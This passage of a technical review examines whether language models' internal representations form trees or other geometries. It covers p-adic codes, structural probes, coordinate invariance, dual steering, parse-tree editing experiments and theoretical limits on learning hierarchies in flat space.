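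The baselines also provide little evidence. N'guessan compared the WordNet model with six standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, but with no hyperbolic model. Only two of the six have accuracy figures. Both are based on decision trees, and they got 99.25% and 95.95% of digits right on average, against 99.99% for the p-adic network.

N'guessan also reports that the learned distances never violate the ultrametric inequality, and that they correlate with depth in the mammal tree at −0.96. Distances between p-adic numbers always satisfy that inequality, even if the numbers are random, and the correlation should be −1 if the codes follow the tree exactly. The paper is inconsistent about the order of the digits. Its proof puts the choice at the root in the lowest digit, as the p-adic distance requires, but its encoding procedure puts the leaf's choice there,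 which would make siblings as far apart as possible.

One of N'guessan's experiments uses 4,898 wines described by 11 measurements, with no given tree. Adding a six-digit p-adic code to the measurements reduced the error in predicting quality scores by 5.3%. But the tree behind the code came from a standard clustering method applied to the real-valued measurements. Adding ordinary cluster labels instead would show whether the p-adic part contributed anything. N'guessan lists learning the tree and the representation together as an open problem.

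### Is the hierarchy already in the geometry?

In *Beyond Archimedean Intelligence*, Toni (2026) proposes a learning system that assigns probabilities to nested balls and learns by changing how it divides each ball's probability among the smaller balls inside it. Toni argues that a p-adic theory of learning should not begin by copying neurons, layers or gradients. The paper has no experiments, and its open problems include what quantity such a system should improve.

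Toni's central claim is that "Hierarchy is not learned. It is geometry." This is true of the tree before anything is placed on it. The p-adic integers already have a branching structure, but that structure doesn't determine whether "dog" and "cat" belong on the same branch. Martins and N'guessan supplied that information through the codes, whereas an ordinary network has to learn it from data.

### Codes for ordinary networks

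None of this work tests whether standard networks already arrange their representations p-adically, and a search of recent preprints found no study that fits p-adic codes to the activations of a standard trained network. The nearest attempt, *On the Applicability of p-adic Numbers in Computational Modules for Neural Networks* (Evgrafov, 2026), uses an ordinary one-input linear regression instead of a network. It fits the regression to medical data, converts the coefficients to 2-adic numbers, computes predictions and converts them back. None of the 20 test predictions came back correctly.

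That failure comes from the number format rather than the geometry. Fractions obey the same arithmetic in both systems, so exact calculation would have returned the original predictions. Evgrafov kept 50 binary digits, which is enough to recover a fraction reliably only if its numerator and denominator are below about 24 million. Ordinary floating-point predictions, written as fractions, usually need much larger numerators and denominators.

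Numbering the branches of any tree fitted to a network's activations would give every item a code. The codes would be informative only if they matched the network's distances more closely than codes fitted to random points with the same covariance match the distances between those points. They would also have to work for inputs left out of the fit.

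## Does either geometry explain or constrain what a network computes?

A network's vectors could fit a tree better than every baseline without the tree affecting what the network does. The strongest reason to doubt that the tree matters is that the distances between vectors at a language model's output can change completely while the model's behaviour stays the same.

### One function, two trees

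Suppose a vocabulary has three words, with unembedding vectors a = (0, 0), b = (2, 0) and c = (0, 3). We then double the first coordinate of all three vectors and halve the first coordinate of every final state that the layers compute.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a to b | 2 | 4 |
| Distance from a to c | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from b to c | 3.61 | 5 |
| An example final state | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
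| Scores of a, b and c | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 3 |

A clustering method that joins the closest pair first groups a with b before the change and a with c after it. The scores stay the same for every final state because each score is a dot product in which the doubling and halving cancel. Park and colleagues showed that the scores also stay the same for any invertible matrix if the final states are multiplied by its inverse transpose.

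Adding one fixed vector to all the unembedding vectors doesn't affect the probabilities either, since it changes every score by the same amount. In 2,048 dimensions, these changes together can move almost any set of up to 2,049 word vectors into almost any other arrangement. The distances between 500 animal words could match a biological taxonomy exactly in one set of coordinates and a pet shop's grouping exactly in another, with identical outputs. The changes can't rearrange a whole vocabulary of 256,000 tokens nearly as freely, but they can still alter the distances between its vectors.

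The objection applies to evidence from nearest neighbours and δ_rel, which depend entirely on the coordinates, but not to evidence from parallelograms. It doesn't apply to the structural probe for parse trees either, because the probe's matrix can adapt to any coordinates, but this means the distances are set by training the probe. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* reports that structural probes find syntactic links far more accurately than distances in the model's raw activation space do. The evidence for a parse tree is that a single learned distance measure works for thousands of new sentences, which doesn't show that the model's own distances form a tree.

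### What could fix the distances?

Normalisation may be one way Euclidean geometry constrains what a network computes. Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Ministral 3 use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates before passing it to the next part of the network. The result depends on the vector's length, and among linear maps, only rotations and reflections preserve every length. Stretching one axis in a middle layer would therefore usually change what the later layers compute, even if their weights were adjusted to compensate.

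Normalisation helps less at the output, because after the last normalisation the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which can compensate for the halving in the example. Some models, such as the smallest Ministral 3, use the same vectors for input and output, so stretching them would also change what enters the first layer. Even where normalisation does fix the distances, later layers may not depend on them, because their weight matrices can discard the directions in which two vectors differ.

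Training also favours some coordinates over others. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so doubling a coordinate of every unembedding vector raises the penalty even if the outputs stay the same. If training left the coordinates arbitrary, we wouldn't expect separately trained models to have similar dot products between words, but Hu and colleagues found that they do. They used CKA, which compares the Gram matrices of two models. It changes if one axis is stretched but not if the whole space is rotated. CKA stayed above 0.7 out of 1 at matching depths for most pairs of models. Language models were much more similar to each other than to word2vec or to vectors from scrambled prompts, so word counts alone don't explain the similarity. However, CKA depends mostly on the few axes with the largest variance, so two models can score well and still differ in the finer branches of a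 taxonomy.

Researchers can also choose coordinates for a specific purpose. Park and colleagues whiten the unembedding vectors to make independent concepts perpendicular. Whitening removes the ambiguity in the example because it gives the same distances for every equivalent set of vectors. Other rules, such as whitening with common words weighted more heavily, would also remove it but would give different distances. Whitening only the three words makes them equidistant, which removes both trees.

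### Measuring closeness by outputs

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting two final states as close if they produce similar output probabilities. It measures the difference between these probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which stays the same under any change of coordinates.

The same step can then have a large effect for one text and a negligible effect for another. If the model gives a and b similar probabilities and c almost none, only the first coordinate of the final state matters. If a and c are the likely outputs instead, only the second does. Park, Nief and colleagues conclude that no flat geometry can fully capture how these vectors encode meaning. They propose a geometry with two kinds of straight line between any two final states, one that mixes their probabilities and one that favours outputs that both states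 make likely. This geometry isn't a tree either, since neither kind of line implies any branching.

The choice of geometry affects steering, which means changing a representation so that the model expresses a chosen concept. The usual method trains a linear probe for the concept and adds the probe's vector to the representation. Suppose the probe's vector in the three-word example is (1, 1). Adding it to the final state (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and the scores become 0, 4 and 6, so the model produces c. In the stretched coordinates, the equivalent probe is (2, 1), and adding it to (0.5, 1) gives (2.5, 2). The scores are then 0, 10 and 6, so the same method applied to the same model produces b instead.

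Park, Nief and colleagues introduce *dual steering*, which avoids this problem. The method averages the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities, and adds the probe's vector to that average. It then finds the final state that would produce the new average. They prove that this state changes the output probabilities least among all final states with the same probe reading.

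In one test, Gemma-3-4B continued a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". As ordinary steering shifted the model towards third-person verbs, it also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to". Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". The proof that dual steering also preserves unrelated concepts assumes a perfect probe and a concept that varies independently of everything else in the output. The proof covers only vectors that the model turns directly into probabilities, so it doesn't show which distances matter in the middle layers.

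### Three standards of evidence

Claims about what a network does with a tree can meet three standards. The weakest is *read-out*, which requires that a researcher can recover the tree from the representations. *Prediction* requires that the researcher can use the recovered tree to predict the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. *Intervention* requires that changing the tree inside the network changes the output in the way the new tree implies. Most of the evidence on word meanings and parse trees described so far meets only the read-out standard.

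If a model organizes word meanings as a tree, it should confuse "dog" with "cat" more often than with "eagle". Saxe and colleagues' network makes such mistakes partway through training, when it has learned coarse distinctions but not fine ones. But any geometry that places dogs near cats predicts the same mistakes, so confusions between words on different branches are more informative. In an ultrametric, "eagle" and "parrot" are equally far from "dog", so the model should mistake "dog" for each equally often. If the geometry instead represents royalty and sex as independent attributes, a model that gets "king" wrong should choose "queen" or "man", which each share one attribute with "king", much more often than "woman".

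Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, examined prediction directly for parse trees. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a similar ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

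Models from which a structural probe recovered more accurate parse trees did not reliably score higher on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical tests. The probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the variance in scores, which could easily be chance. The relation was slightly negative for subject-verb agreement, where a tree should help most, and significant only for agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to. That single correlation is weak evidence, because a control probe that ignored syntax also correlated strongly with one of the grammatical tests.

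Agarwal and colleagues also checked, for individual sentences from the hardest tests, whether the probe found the relevant link, such as the one between a subject and its verb, and whether the model passed. The two results agreed only 40 to 60% of the time. If a probe finds the link in half of the sentences and its success is unrelated to the model's, the two results will agree half of the time, however good the model is.

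The models may still use parse trees. With only 32 models, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation was at least about 0.5. All the models might also rely on their trees and differ in BLiMP scores for other reasons. To find out whether a model uses its tree, researchers have to change the tree and see whether the model's output changes.

### Editing the parse tree

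Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) did this in *What if This Modified That?* with sentences that have two possible parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

They took BERT's representation of the sentence at one layer and a probe already trained to predict parse trees from that layer. Keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the representation by gradient descent until the probe produced the parse they wanted. They then passed the edited representation through BERT's remaining layers.

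Edits made through distance probes shifted BERT's predictions for the missing word in the direction the new parse implies. With the most flexible distance probe, which had three layers, edits toward the plural parse at BERT's layers 4 to 21 raised the probability of plural verbs more than edits toward the singular parse did. Both edits start from the same sentence, so general damage to the representation can't explain the difference. Edits through probes for a word's depth below the root had no consistent effect. BERT may therefore use something like the distances between words without using their depth.

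The successful edits aren't evidence for one exact geometry. The multi-layer probes worked better than the linear one, so BERT may not use the squared Euclidean distance that Hewitt and Manning's probe measures. Tucker and colleagues also tested a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. The probes recovered parse trees from this model well, and the edits produced the intended new trees, but the model's answers didn't change consistently.

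This model may encode syntax without using it, or it may store the same information in several places. If the probe reads one copy and the later layers read another, editing the probe's copy will have no effect, so a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) lists such redundancy among the causes of misleading probe results and cites later work that addresses it with dropout, which hides random parts of the data during training.

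*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) extended the method to GPT-2, which reads from left to right. The words "Even though the band left the party" can be parsed in two ways. Either the band left the party and a new clause has to follow, or the band left and "the party" begins the next clause, as in "the party went on". The paper edited GPT-2's representations towards each parse and measured how likely each continuation became.

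The edits worked with a small neural network that predicts a parser's next step from two word vectors, but not with a geometric probe that derives the same steps from distances and depths. The paper reports that, at the most responsive layer, the edit made the "went on" type of continuation about 8 times as likely, but it also gives the effect as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20. It describes the effects overall as small in absolute terms, and suggests that GPT-2 represents the unfinished parse, but not necessarily as distances. The geometric probe might also have failed because its fixed rule for turning distances into parsing steps was wrong.

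More recent work on larger models has examined their representations but not their outputs. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compared questions such as "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" In the standard parse, the pronoun is one link from the verb in both. But in all 13 models, the probe placed the pronoun and verb closer together in the "think" question than in "What did she see him eat?", and farther apart in the "expect" question. The representations therefore contain distinctions that are missing from the tree used to train the probe.

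The study then used *activation patching*, which copies a representation from one run of the model into another. Replacing the representation of the main verb ("think" or "expect") moved two of the later probe distances in opposite directions in 8 of the 13 models, as the paper's theory of clauses predicts. The verb's representation therefore helps cause the pattern that the probe measures. The study didn't test whether the model's choice of words depends on that pattern.

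*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) connects an internal structure to the output. It describes representations as sums of *fillers*, such as words, bound to *roles*, such as positions in a structure. The researchers fitted a model of these bindings and used it to build patches for OLMo-2-13B, instead of copying real representations. Across layers and 14 token positions, the built patches restored OLMo-2-13B's original behaviour almost exactly as well as copied ones. In general, a role can be a position in a tree, so a sum of bindings can store a tree in ordinary vector space without distances that match path lengths. The result supports the additive description, but it doesn't test whether distances matter.

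### Moving a concept to another branch

For word meanings, Park and colleagues' table of interventions covers only the output layer, where the effects follow from the vectors by arithmetic. Sakata and colleagues swapped one parent's vector for another's in the network's internal layers. This made Llama 3.1 8B place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan and identify the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but they could not make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player.

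They also compared three ways to obtain the parent vectors. The simplest averages the vectors of a parent's children. Another uses a support vector machine to find a boundary between the children of different parents. The third, their own, uses the linear maps described earlier.

| Parent vectors from | Organisations: correct parent | Organisations: successful edits | Locations: correct parent | Locations: successful edits |
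|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of children | 35% | 7% | 41% | 42% |
| Support vector machine | 72% | 35% | 55% | 58% |
| Linear maps | 93% | 57% | 68% | 67% |

For all three methods, success at reading organisations and locations didn't match success at editing them. The support vector machine, for instance, was better at identifying the parents of organisations than those of locations, but much better at changing answers about locations. Directions that separate categories well are therefore not always the ones the model uses to answer. An edit could also count as successful just by making "France" less likely, even if "Germany" was still an unlikely answer.

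These edits show that the model uses information about a concept's parent, but it could do that with a flat list of labels. If it used a tree, an edit at one level would also have predictable effects at the others. Moving Paris from France to Germany should leave it in Europe, while moving it to Japan should also move it to Asia. Sakata and colleagues scored each edit only at the level they changed. Since their vectors could place Leping in India and in Eastern Asia at the same time, an edit at one level might well leave the other inconsistent with it.

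The prompt may matter too, since changing it moves the representations of different words in different directions. Hu and colleagues therefore call steering with a single vector a useful approximation that leaves out meaningful differences between words. They also found the movements regular enough to predict across models. They used the similarities between word movements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict how held-out words would move in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models, and the predictions were consistently better than with shuffled similarities.

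They also found that models whose movements more closely resembled those of Qwen2.5-32B tended to score higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.78. They acknowledge that better training data could cause both. They did not edit any representations to see whether the outputs changed, and their measurements don't distinguish a tree from other shared arrangements.

### Does flat space make hierarchies harder to learn?

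A geometry could also limit what a network can learn. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, argues that Euclidean representations of bounded radius make some simple hierarchical tasks exponentially hard.

- A tree with m branches at each split and R levels has m^R leaves. If all of them have to fit in a ball of radius B in k flat dimensions, some leaves from distant branches must end up very close together.
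- Take two such leaves and a task that labels one branch +1 and the other −1. On the tree, the label changes gradually, because the leaves are far apart. In the flat representation, it has to change over a tiny distance.
- The paper measures this steepness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the greatest change in a function's output per unit of distance. For a regular tree, the constant must be at least a fixed multiple of m^(R/(2k))/B.

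If training limits how steep the network's function can be, the network can't learn the task exactly. If training allows enough steepness, the paper's bound on the number of training examples grows exponentially with depth. Hyperbolic space has enough room to keep the leaves apart, so the labels don't have to change steeply. The paper's method then learns the path from the root to an unknown leaf with roughly mR log(mR) examples.

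Real networks meet some of these assumptions. Normalisation limits the length of the vectors that each part of the network reads, so the radius is bounded, and the width is fixed. But the theorem concerns what happens as the tree gets deeper at a fixed width. As with Rauniyar's rule for distortion, the factor m^(R/(2k)) is close to 1 for a binary tree of 20 levels in 2,048 dimensions. The tree would need about 13,600 levels for this factor to reach 10.

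Limits on steepness are also loose in practice. The paper notes that weight decay effectively limits the Lipschitz constant, but steepness can multiply across the layers of a deep network. If each of 30 layers stretched a difference by a factor of 1.5, the network would stretch it by a factor of about 190,000.

The comparison between the geometries is also uneven, because the method that learns quickly in hyperbolic space is given the tree in advance. At each level, it chooses the child with the most positive labels. This requires no hyperbolic distances, so the method would work equally well with Euclidean vectors as long as no two leaves coincided. In Euclidean space, the paper instead allows any function below a certain steepness. A hyperbolic learner with the same freedom could give each of the m^R leaves its own label, because the leaves are far apart, so it would also need exponentially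 many examples in the worst case. Trained hyperbolic models that do not use their curvature would lose the extra room that hyperbolic space provides, too.

The paper also proves a limit that comes from the number of dimensions, whether or not the vectors form a tree. A balanced binary tree with N leaves has N − 1 splits, each of which separates one group of leaves from another. The predictions of a linear readout from k features can capture, on average, at most a fraction k/(N − 1) of these splits. With 2,048 features and about a million leaves, that is 0.2%. This limit applies to linear readouts, such as the scores a language model computes from its final state. The paper extends it to networks with non-linear layers after the k features, but the proof doesn't support that, because a non-linear function can reproduce any split from a single feature that gives every leaf a different number.
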